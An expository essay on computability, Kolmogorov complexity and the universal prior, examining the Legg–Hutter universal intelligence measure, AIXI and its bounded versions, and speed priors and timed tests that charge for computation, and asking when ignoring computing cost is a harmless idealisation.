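# Formal measures of intelligence that ignore computing cost, and the safety arguments built on them

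## Computability, description length and computing cost

Several influential theories in artificial intelligence are compute-free, meaning that they describe what an ideal learner or agent would do with no limit on time or memory. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, the ideal learner weighs every program that could have produced the data. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, picks its actions by a similar weighing. Real machines always work under a resource bound, a limit on the steps or memory that a program may use. Writers on AI risk nonetheless draw conclusions about real machines from compute-free theories, and so do people who claim to have proved that safe AI, or AI beyond human ability, is impossible. Judging such arguments requires some theory of computation, most of which was developed between 1936 and the 1970s.

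### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing tried to define precisely what a person does when calculating by a fixed procedure with pencil and paper. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes his model as a machine with an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank, and a head that scans one cell at a time. A finite table of rules controls the head. Each rule pairs a current state and a scanned symbol with an action (write a symbol, or move one cell left or right) and a next state. The machine performs one action per time step and halts when no rule matches its current state and scanned symbol. Its input is the string of 0s and 1s on the tape at the start.

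Each Turing machine has a finite table of rules, which can be written as a string of bits, so all the machines can be numbered T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. A universal machine U takes a pair (i, x), reconstructs the rules of Tᵢ and applies them to x, so that U(i, x) = Tᵢ(x). Apart from its finite memory, a laptop is a universal machine, because it reads programs as data and runs them all on the same hardware. Python, Lisp and Conway's Game of Life can compute exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this class includes every function a person could compute by following a fixed procedure.

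The Turing machine model ignores limits on computing resources, since the tape is unlimited and the number of steps doesn't matter. Bédard notes that a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer but needs exponentially more time. He then leaves quantum computers out because his subject is what machines can compute, regardless of how long they take.

Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no single program solves them correctly for every input. The most famous is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever halts on a given input. Suppose a program H did this correctly for every program and every input. We could then use H to build a program D that takes the text of a program p and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever; if H outputs no, D halts. Now suppose D is given its own text. If D halts,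 then H output yes, so D loops forever. If D loops forever, then H output no, so D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

That result is narrower than it may sound. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. No amount of waiting can confirm that a program will run forever, though people can often work this out by reasoning. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) describes a program that takes a polynomial and searches the natural numbers for a point where it equals zero. Given x₁² − x₂² − x₃² − 1, the program stops at (1, 0, 0). Given x₁² + 1, it runs forever, because squares are never negative. Other cases are much harder. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, but nobody could be sure that such a search never halts until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

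Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to nearly every question about what a program does. In Brossard's formulation, no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

Bédard illustrates the proof with the function n + 1. A program that could decide whether any given program computes this function could also be used to solve the halting problem. For any program p and input x, one can write a wrapper that, on input n, first runs p on x, discards the result and then outputs n + 1. The wrapper computes n + 1 if and only if p halts on x, so deciding whether it computes n + 1 also decides whether p halts on x. Much the same wrapper works for any other semantic property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text,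 such as its length, or whether a program halts on a given input within a thousand steps, which can be checked by running it for that many steps.

### The shortest description

Compare a string of a million ones with a record of a million coin flips. Under a fair coin the two are equally probable, yet one of them has an obvious pattern. Kolmogorov complexity captures the difference by asking for a program. Fix a universal machine U and write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. Then

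K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

the length of the shortest program that outputs x, however long it runs. The Python line print("1"*10**6) produces the million ones and takes 16 characters, or 128 bits. For the coin flips there is almost certainly nothing much better than a program that contains the whole record and prints it, at a cost of about a million bits. Appearances can mislead here. The first ten billion digits of π pass for random if one only counts how often each digit occurs, but a short program generates them all.

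A string of n random bits almost certainly cannot be shortened by much, because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Shortening one by 10 bits or more takes a program of at most n − 10 bits, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 such programs. Each outputs at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 512 of the n-bit strings can be shortened by 10 bits or more. For 20 bits, the share is less than 1 in half a million. These limits hold however clever the compression is and however long it runs.

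The definition mentions a particular machine U, and another universal machine V would give other numbers. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two such machines (of the standard kind, which can run each other's programs behind a fixed preamble) there is a constant b with

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ b for every string x.

A program for V becomes a program for U when a V-interpreter is put in front of it, which adds a constant length because the interpreter is the same whatever x is. Bédard rightly calls this constant irrelevant for large enough strings, but it can dominate the description length of a single short string. For any string, one can design a universal machine that prints it when given the one-bit program 0 and treats every program that begins with a 1 as an ordinary program. A claim that a particular thing is simple therefore needs either a lot of data or a reason for the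 choice of machine.

K is also uncomputable. If a program could compute it, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one with K(x) above a million bits. The second program consists of the first one, a few instructions and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to write down. If the second program is shorter than a million bits, it prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If the first program is too long for this, a larger threshold works. One can approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one so far that has printed x. But one cannot generally tell when the search has reached K(x), because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x.

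Solomonoff turned description length into a probability. Imagine feeding U a program whose bits come from coin flips. The chance that it outputs x is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x.

The universal prior includes every program that produces the data, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Bédard explains that in Solomonoff's first version, the sum of the weights diverges if the machine can ignore extra bits at the end of a program. There are 2ⁿ possible endings of length n, and each multiplies the program's weight by 2⁻ⁿ, so every length n adds the same amount to the sum. The solution is to require programs to mark their own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights of such a set never add up to more than 1. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, which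 add up to exactly 1. Bédard adopts the same requirement for the programs in the definition of K. Prediction usually uses a variant of the prior that includes every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and compares the total weight of the programs that output 1 next with the total weight of those that output 0.

This prior is appealing for two reasons. First, m(x) lies between 2^(−K(x)) and a constant times 2^(−K(x)). The shortest program therefore nearly determines the total, and weighing all programs gives almost the same result as preferring the simplest explanation. Second, for any probability distribution μ that a program can compute, there is a constant c such that μ(x) ≤ c·m(x) for all x. Someone who starts from the universal prior can thus do worse than someone who knew the true distribution, but only by a fixed factor. That factor can be enormous, since a 100-byte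 interpreter takes 800 bits, and that difference in description length can change the probability by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰⁰.

The formula for m has no term for time, so a program that finishes in ten steps has the same weight as one of equal length that needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

### Running time

A program's length gives no computable upper bound on how long it can run before halting. Let B(n) be the largest number of steps that any halting program of at most n bits takes. If some computable function f satisfied f(n) ≥ B(n) for every n, one could solve the halting problem by running any n-bit program for f(n) steps, since a program still running at that point would never halt. A theory of computing cost therefore has to count steps directly.

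The standard measure of computing cost is how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. Growth is polynomial if it is bounded by some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it goes up like 2ⁿ. At n = 100 and a billion steps per second, n³ steps take a millisecond and 2ⁿ steps take about 40 trillion years. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle inputs ten times as long in the same time if the number of steps is n³, but only about ten bits longer if it is 2ⁿ. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle but the number of steps grows too fast for it to be solved in practice on large inputs.

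P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some program answers in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a yes answer always comes with evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. Three billion users form more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ groups of that size, and Fortnow knows of no way to find a group of mutual friends that is significantly better than trying them all. Tens of thousands of problems, from route planning to satisfying a logical formula, are equivalent to the general version of this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

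Whether P equals NP is still unknown. Most computer scientists, including Fortnow, think the two differ, though he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, who wrote in November 2026 that a proof "is not far". That same week, Anthropic and OpenAI had published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns the determinant of a matrix, which can be computed quickly, and the permanent, which has the same formula without the minus signs. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent cannot be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Fortnow does not think this brings P versus NP within reach, since circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computation.

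Some problems certainly lie outside P. One is deciding whether a program halts within t steps, where t is written in binary. Running the program for up to t steps gives the answer, but a t of a hundred digits already allows more steps than any computer could take, and by a classical theorem no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the length of the input. Bounding an undecidable problem can therefore make it decidable without making it practical to solve.

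A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. Fortnow's brute-force search takes on the order of n³⁰⁰ steps when the group size is fixed at 300, which is polynomial in n. He also points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that existing solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P and NP differ.

The second possibility depends on the difference between the worst case and the typical case. All the classes above describe the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. The typical case concerns inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and the two can differ widely even for simple tasks. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks an item, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats this on each part. If it always picks the first item, it needs about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million entries in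 random order. It needs about 500 billion if the list is already in order, because each split removes only one item. The distribution matters as much as the method here, because an office whose lists arrive nearly sorted would regularly hit the slow case.

Undecidability is a worst-case notion too. Any program that tries to decide halting and always gives an answer must be wrong on infinitely many inputs, since a finite list of errors could be corrected, but this does not establish how often those inputs occur among the programs people write. Cryptography, by contrast, needs problems that are hard for randomly drawn keys, because a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to find. P ≠ NP alone would not guarantee that such problems exist.

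### Regular and singular limits

Compute-free theories are idealisations, and so is a frictionless plane. Physics students learn a great deal from frictionless planes. They also learn that neglecting a small quantity sometimes changes the answer completely, and there is a standard equation for showing when:

εx² + x − 1 = 0.

At ε = 0, the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 reduces to x − 1 = 0, which has one root, x = 1. At ε = 0.01 it has two roots, near 0.99 and −101. The second root lies close to −1/ε, so it is near −10,001 at ε = 0.0001 and moves off without limit as ε shrinks. Setting ε to zero at the outset loses this root, so the limit is called singular. The limit is regular for x² + εx − 1 = 0, whose roots are 1 and −1 at ε = 0 and about 0.995 and −1.005 at ε = 0.01. Dropping a small ε from this equation barely changes the roots.

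Even for the first equation, whether ε can be set to zero depends on the question. Doing so is harmless if we only want to know whether there is a root near 1, but it gives the wrong answer if we want to know how many roots there are or how large the largest is.

For computation, ε can be taken as 1/T, where T is the number of steps available, so a theory that ignores computing cost has ε = 0. The limit is regular if a very large finite bound gives nearly the same behaviour as no bound, and singular if the behaviour differs in kind. Rice's theorem is a clear singular case. Brossard observes that exhaustive enumeration decides any semantic property of programs that stop within T steps and have at most N possible states. This is true for T = 10¹⁰⁰ as well as T = 1,000, but not once the bound is removed. The contrast mostly disappears when we consider what a checker with realistic computing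 resources can find out by enumeration, since nobody can enumerate 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

The time-bounded description length of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within T steps. As T grows, this length never increases, and at some finite T it reaches K(x), the length of the shortest program with no time limit. No computable function of the string's length gives a T that is always large enough, because such a function would make K computable. The two lengths may therefore agree only when T is far more steps than any physical machine could run.

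An argument that starts from a theory that ignores computing cost and ends with a claim about real machines sets ε to zero at some step. Each such argument depends on whether removing the resource bound is harmless, in this sense, for its conclusion, and in the case of the universal prior this is disputed.

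## What the universal intelligence measure and AIXI leave out

Solomonoff built the universal prior to predict data. Marcus Hutter extended it to agents that act, and he and his student Shane Legg used the prior's weights to score agents' intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs and chess programs. They distilled many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition as a formula, deliberately leaving out how much computation an agent uses.

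### The formula

At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins it can do no better than always guess one head, which is right half the time, but an agent that notices a bias in the coins can earn more.

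The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

The theory treats the agent π as a rule that gives an action, or probabilities for the possible actions, after every possible history. An environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities some program can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ, which lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. As in the universal prior, each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

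The weights must be uneven, because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, which ordinary intelligence tests also assume. A test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 counts 10 as correct, although some polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

The effect is easy to see with three environments and two agents, A and B.

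| K(μ) | Weight | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.341 | 0.219 |

A scores well above B, even though B has the higher plain average (0.667 against 0.633). A gets 0.225 from the simplest environment alone, which is more than B gets from all three.

Legg and Hutter intended some of this bias toward simple environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it excels at one fairly complex task but fails at trivial ones. A crude learner that just records which action has worked best after each observation scores higher. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) objects that the bias goes too far, because almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score. The weights sum to at most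 1, so environments beyond some complexity must hardly affect the score. But the figure of 100 is too definite, because the cut-off depends on the universal machine, and complex environments are so numerous that their small weights can add up.

### Agents that think for ever

V(π, μ) depends on which actions the agent takes, not on how it arrives at them. The environment responds only after the agent acts, however long that takes. As Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), two agents that act identically therefore get the same score, even if one needs so much more computation that in practice it would never act.

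Chess, for example, has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A short program could list them all, mark every checkmate as won or lost, and work backwards until each position had a value. It would then always choose a move that leads to the best value available. In an environment that plays perfect chess, no agent can score higher than this program. The score does not depend on how long the program takes to move. At a billion billion positions per second, its first move would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ years, more than 200 million times the age of the universe.

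Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats ignoring limits on computation as an advantage. He notes that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, along with the NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. It would not make driving a car trivial, because nobody has stated precisely what the problem is. An agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn how that world works while acting in it. The best way to do this isn't obvious even when the agent has unlimited time, and Hutter proposes AIXI as the answer.

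### AIXI and its bounded version

AIXI starts from a mixture of all environments. In the notation of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, slightly simplified, the mixture is

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), summed over all environments ν.

Each a is an action and each e is a percept, meaning an observation together with its reward. The term ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) is the probability that environment ν responds to those actions with those percepts. AIXI is the agent that would collect the most expected reward if ξ were the true environment:

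AIXI = the π that maximises V(π, ξ).

Suppose only two environments were possible, with weights of ¼ and ⅛. If the percepts so far had a probability of ¼ in the first environment and 1 in the second, AIXI would multiply each weight by the matching probability to get 1/16 and ⅛, making the second environment twice as likely as the first. It would then work through every possible future sequence of actions and percepts and pick the action with the highest expected reward under the updated weights.

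V(π, ξ) is the same weighted sum as Υ(π), apart from technical differences in how the two papers keep total reward finite and which environments they allow. AIXI therefore has the highest possible universal intelligence. That score is not independent evidence that the measure is right, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI.

No program can compute AIXI's actions in general, because the weights depend on K, which is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter add that the planning would be infeasible even if K were known. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per step, looking 50 steps ahead means considering 4⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰.

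Computable agents can nevertheless get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter prove this with an agent that looks up AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and takes any actions afterwards, where k is large enough that later rewards barely affect the score. This result has little bearing on machines that anyone could build. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, k must be about 90 before the remaining rewards make up less than 1% of the total. With two possible percepts per step, the table then has about 10²⁷ entries, and the proof gives no method for computing them.

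Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers every program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per action. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward. AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a formal proof that they never overstate this estimate, so it excludes programs that perform well but lack such a proof. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, it does at least as well as any program within the limits for which a short enough proof exists.

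AIXItl takes on the order of t·2^l steps to choose each action, because it runs about 2^l programs for up to t steps each. For l = 1,000, which is only 125 characters of code, that is about 10³⁰¹ times t. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps, enough for AIXItl to choose a single action using programs of up to 118 bits, if each program took one step. Before it starts, AIXItl must also search through all possible proofs up to a chosen length. Hutter expects this search to take much longer than the rest, because proofs are typically far longer than the programs they concern.

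In Hutter's discussion of encryption, AIXI can in one sense easily read a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Given the public key and the encrypted text, it only has to learn the decryption rule, and a very short program can decrypt the message by trying every possible factor of the key. For a 2,048-bit key, this can mean trying up to 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates. Hutter explicitly describes AIXI as efficient in its use of data, which he separates from computing time. RSA's security depends on computing time, so the AIXI result doesn't imply that a superintelligent machine could read all encrypted traffic.

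### The choice of universal machine

Unlimited computation doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour either. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine. In prediction, switching machines adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of errors, because the data don't depend on the predictions. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter show that no comparable guarantee is possible for AIXI.

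Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first departure from it. Some universal machine gives this environment about 99% of the total weight. An AIXI built on that machine expects less than 0.01 from any departure, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Because it never departs, it never sees evidence against this environment, and the weight stays at 99% however long the agent runs.

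The resulting behaviour can be very poor. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will also get only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half right on average. The same method can distort the measure itself. For a given AIXI, some other universal machine yields a version of Υ on which that AIXI scores close to 0 and other agents score close to 1. There is also a version on which an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. For agents with a fixed lifetime, some choice of machine gives every agent the same score.

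Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural. Choosing a natural machine might avoid the problem, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. Requiring the machine to be simple may not exclude the bad ones either. In the example above, the bad machine needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. For the ordinary machine to run the bad machine's programs, it needs little more than a description of itself and of the policy, and the policy "do nothing" has a very short description.

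Legg and Hutter had cited a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that, for the class of all computable environments, every remaining optimality result is either trivial or depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. They describe AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence.

I don't think more computation, or a charge for it, would solve this, because what the agent lacks is information.

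Hutter described the difficulty in 2003 with a pair of worlds. In the first world, one action leads to full reward forever and the other to none; in the second, the outcomes are swapped. No agent can do well in both without knowing in advance which one it is in. Extra exploration helps an agent escape a bad prior, but Leike and Hutter note that the known method requires actions that the agent considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

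### Approximations that run

Joel Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI that runs on ordinary computers. Their Monte Carlo AIXI replaces the sum over all programs with a mixture of much simpler models, which predict the next percept from a limited stretch of recent history. It also simulates a random sample of possible futures instead of working through all of them. Schaul and colleagues report that the agent learned to act reasonably well in several simple mazes and games, including Tic-Tac-Toe and Pac-Man. This was a respectable result for a general learner around 2010. However, the agent is no longer universal, because it misses any pattern that depends on events further back than its models reach.

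Legg and Veness (2011) give a practical version of the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generate random programs in BF, a language with eight basic symbols, and use each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so the sampling already gives them more weight and there is no need to compute K. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a turn; about 90% of programs stay within that limit. They run each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that a random agent scores zero.

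Legg and Veness tested Monte Carlo AIXI against a random agent, an agent that tracks the average reward of each action, and three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation. Over 100,000 turns the agents finished in the expected order, with Monte Carlo AIXI first, but it learned slowly and did not rank first in shorter trials. Raising the limit of 1,000 steps made no measurable difference. Small changes to the language left the results qualitatively the same, although all the agents took longer to learn when there were more possible actions and observations. This consistency is some evidence that the worst cases of machine dependence are rare in practice, though it comes from only one family of closely related machines.

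The time limit in this test applies to the environments, not the agents. Monte Carlo AIXI needed so much more computation than the other agents that Legg and Veness did not give it the 10,000 samples the others got, but its score does not account for that extra computation. Its score also rose steadily as they let it run more simulations per move. The practical test, like the original measure, therefore leaves out the agent's computation. Legg and Hutter had suggested replacing K with a quantity that also counts running time, such as the speed prior, but that too would count only the environment's computation.

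### The case for ignoring computing cost

Legg and Hutter consider a resource limit in the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if such limits are an unavoidable part of reality, all real agents are subject to them and the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, because someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter do consider efficiency important, but as an engineering goal.

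The first half of this argument is weaker than the second. The formula scores the rule that a program computes, and the exhaustive chess program computes a perfect rule even if no machine could ever finish calculating its first move. Physical limits affect the score only if π describes what a particular machine does by a deadline, in which case the environment also needs a rule for what happens when no move arrives. The rat example is persuasive partly because we imagine the rat answering in reasonable time.

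Legg and Hutter respond similarly to a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a machine passes the Turing test by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. If an agent performs well in a wide range of environments, they do not care how it does so. This is a consistent view of ability, but it means that a high score is no evidence that anyone could build the agent.

Legg and Hutter have a better reply to the objection that their measure is uncomputable. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random infinite sequence, which is one with no significant regularity. No finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence meets this definition, but defining randomness as passing a particular set of tests would be worse, because someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. They likewise want an ideal definition of intelligence first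 and practical tests that approximate it afterwards.

Alexander defends infinite idealisations by comparing them to Turing machines, whose endless tapes spare computer scientists from choosing an arbitrary memory limit. The comparison is fair, but it gives more support to using the theory to show what real machines can't do than to show what they can. If no Turing machine can solve a problem, no laptop can either, but a problem that a Turing machine can solve may still be far beyond any laptop. Similarly, limits that hold for every agent apply to real machines, but AIXI's successes may not carry over. For example, Hutter describes a set of environments in which only one of N possible actions earns a reward and nothing indicates which. For any agent, there is an environment in this set where it fails N − 1 times before finding the right action. A lock with a million codes can therefore take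 999,999 failed attempts, however much computation is available.

Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, wants AIXI to play a central role in the theory of agents. His series of posts *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes to formalize, within the theory, the limitations that people informally attribute to AIXI, including those that concern bounded agents. He expects that many of them can be repaired there or do not arise in practice. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) apply this approach to the complaint that AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, and try to prove that the alleged failures occur. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is largely about agents that are part of their environment, grants that AIXI is a good theoretical model of agents that are separate from it.

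Wyeth accepts that any approximation of AIXI has to cope with limited computing resources, and he values AIXI as the limit that approximations approach. He doubts that the particular way they cope will be essential to understanding the important properties of early superintelligent systems. He is right only if the limit is regular for those properties, meaning that approximations approach AIXI's behavior as resources grow, and if real machines get close enough to the limit. Breaking RSA by brute force meets the first condition, because a finite machine can do it given enough time, but not the second, because it can take up to 2¹⁰²⁴ trial divisions.

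## Measures that charge for computation

A program that breaks an RSA key by trying every possible factor is short, so the universal prior gives it a high weight however many steps it needs. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed a simple correction, adding the logarithm of the program's running time to its length. Later researchers added penalties for computation to priors, intelligence tests and definitions of rational behaviour. Organisations that test current AI systems also report some time and cost figures. It matters which computation a measure counts. Some measures count the environment's computing time but not the agent's, and others count the computation needed to run a program but not the computation needed to find it.

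### Levin's Kt

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write Levin's measure as

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log t(p, x) }, taken over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x and the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose two programs print the same string. Program A is 100 bits long and takes 2⁶⁰ steps, while program B is 130 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps. Judged by length alone, A is the better description. With running time included, A scores 160 and B scores 140, so the order reverses.

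The penalty for computation is still very small. A's 2⁶⁰ steps would take about 36 years at a billion steps per second, but they add only 60 bits to its score, as much as fewer than eight characters of code. If A took nine minutes, it would score 139 and beat B, even though B finishes in a microsecond.

The logarithm makes more sense as a measure of the work needed to find a program. Levin's search method works in phases, and in phase i it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time. A program that prints x does so in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. The search therefore finds B in phase 140, while A would not finish until phase 160, after about a million times as much work. Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time this search takes to produce x from nothing. Unlike K, it is also computable,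 because once one program has printed x, no program still running can have a much lower score.

Kt also removes the advantage of brute force. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, trying up to 2¹⁰²⁴ candidate factors adds about 1,024 bits to the score of the short decryption program, about the same as writing the correct factor into it. But someone who already has both A and B and just wants the output cares about the 36 years, not their logarithm.

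### The speed prior

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber used Levin's search to define the speed prior, a computable alternative to Solomonoff's. It gives phase i a weight of 2⁻ⁱ and multiplies this by 2^(−|p|) for each program that prints the data in that phase. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this comes to

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p that print x.

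They also propose a variant that follows Kt more directly:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

The two priors treat the programs from the example differently.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 bits | 130 bits |
| Steps | 2⁶⁰ | 2¹⁰ |
| Weight in the universal prior | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ |
| Weight in S_Kt | 2⁻¹⁶⁰ | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ |
| Weight in S_Fast | 2⁻²⁶⁰ | 2⁻²⁷⁰ |

Schmidhuber's Speed Prior still favours the slow program, by a factor of about a thousand. A program's length counts twice, because it helps determine the phase in which the program finishes and also sets the program's weight within that phase. The 30 extra bits in B, the fast program, therefore lower its weight by a factor of 2^60, while its shorter running time raises it by only 2^50.

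Unlike the universal prior, both priors still penalise slow computation. Under S_Kt, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t, and S_Fast has a similar limit. As the data grow longer, programs much slower than the fastest explanation contribute a share of the total probability that approaches zero.

Filan and colleagues proved the first general guarantees for predictions based on such priors. Their result for S_Kt covers any source of data whose probabilities some program can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. Let L be the expected number of errors over n predictions for someone who knows the true probabilities. Someone who uses S_Kt instead can expect at most

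2D + 2√(L·D)

additional errors, where D grows no faster than log n. If D were 20, a predictor facing a sequence with no randomness would make at most 40 errors in total. If the informed predictor made 10,000 errors, S_Kt would add at most 934. The proof works because S_Kt never gives the data less than their true probability divided by some polynomial in n, and the logarithm of a polynomial grows like log n. For Solomonoff's prior D stays below a constant, so the price of charging for time is modest. The hidden constants depend on the source, however, and can be large.

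Schmidhuber's version has the same logarithmic guarantee for sequences without randomness. For random data the proof fails, because penalizing length twice replaces the true probability with its square. For coin flips the resulting bound grows in proportion to n, so it guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound exists for S_Fast in the random case, but leave the question open.

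The known method for approximating the prior S_Fast takes exponential time in the length of the data, and the one for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time. An algorithm that needs 2^(2ⁿ) steps already needs 2¹⁰²⁴ at n = 10. On data from a polynomial-time program, the running times fall to polynomial for S_Fast and exponential for S_Kt. S_Kt has the better guarantee but takes longer to approximate in both cases.

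No algorithm could reduce either running time to polynomial for all data. Suppose some program computed S_Kt in polynomial time. Another program could run it at each step and output whichever bit S_Kt gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence would also take polynomial time to compute, so S_Kt should make only about log n errors on it, but it would get every bit wrong. Filan and colleagues note that Solomonoff's prior similarly predicts every computable sequence and is itself uncomputable. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence computable within a resource bound must exceed that bound. The speed prior penalizes hypotheses for their running time but doesn't limit the running time of the predictor that weighs them.

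### Timing the agent

A test of intelligence that counts only the environment's computation also ignores the agent's. Schaul and colleagues replace K(μ) in Legg and Hutter's formula with the length of the environment's description plus the logarithm of the time needed to compute an episode. They then look for a way to include the agent's time as well. Dividing the agent's reward by the resources it uses can favor agents that act quickly and earn little, which they call "hyperactive". For example, an agent that thinks for ten seconds and earns 0.8 gets 0.08 per second, while one that acts at random in a thousandth of a second and earns 0.01 gets 10 per second.

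They prefer to give each agent a fixed amount of time and average its reward over the episodes it completes. The agent begins with a learning period in which rewards don't count, and chooses when to switch irreversibly to the scored period. This lets a program that learns slowly compete fairly with one that reasons well from the start. Ideally the environment doesn't wait, so an agent that hasn't decided on an action misses its turn. The exhaustive chess program, which got a perfect score on Legg and Hutter's measure, would run out of time before it finished listing positions.

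José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe published a detailed proposal along these lines in 2010, in *Measuring Universal Intelligence*. The examiner can stop their anytime test at any moment, and the score becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test begins with very simple environments and very short periods. If the agent does well, it moves to more complex environments and longer periods, and if the agent does badly, to easier ones. The same procedure can therefore suit both a slow animal and a fast program. Rewards balance out so that random behaviour earns zero on average, so an agent gains nothing by acting randomly at a faster rate.

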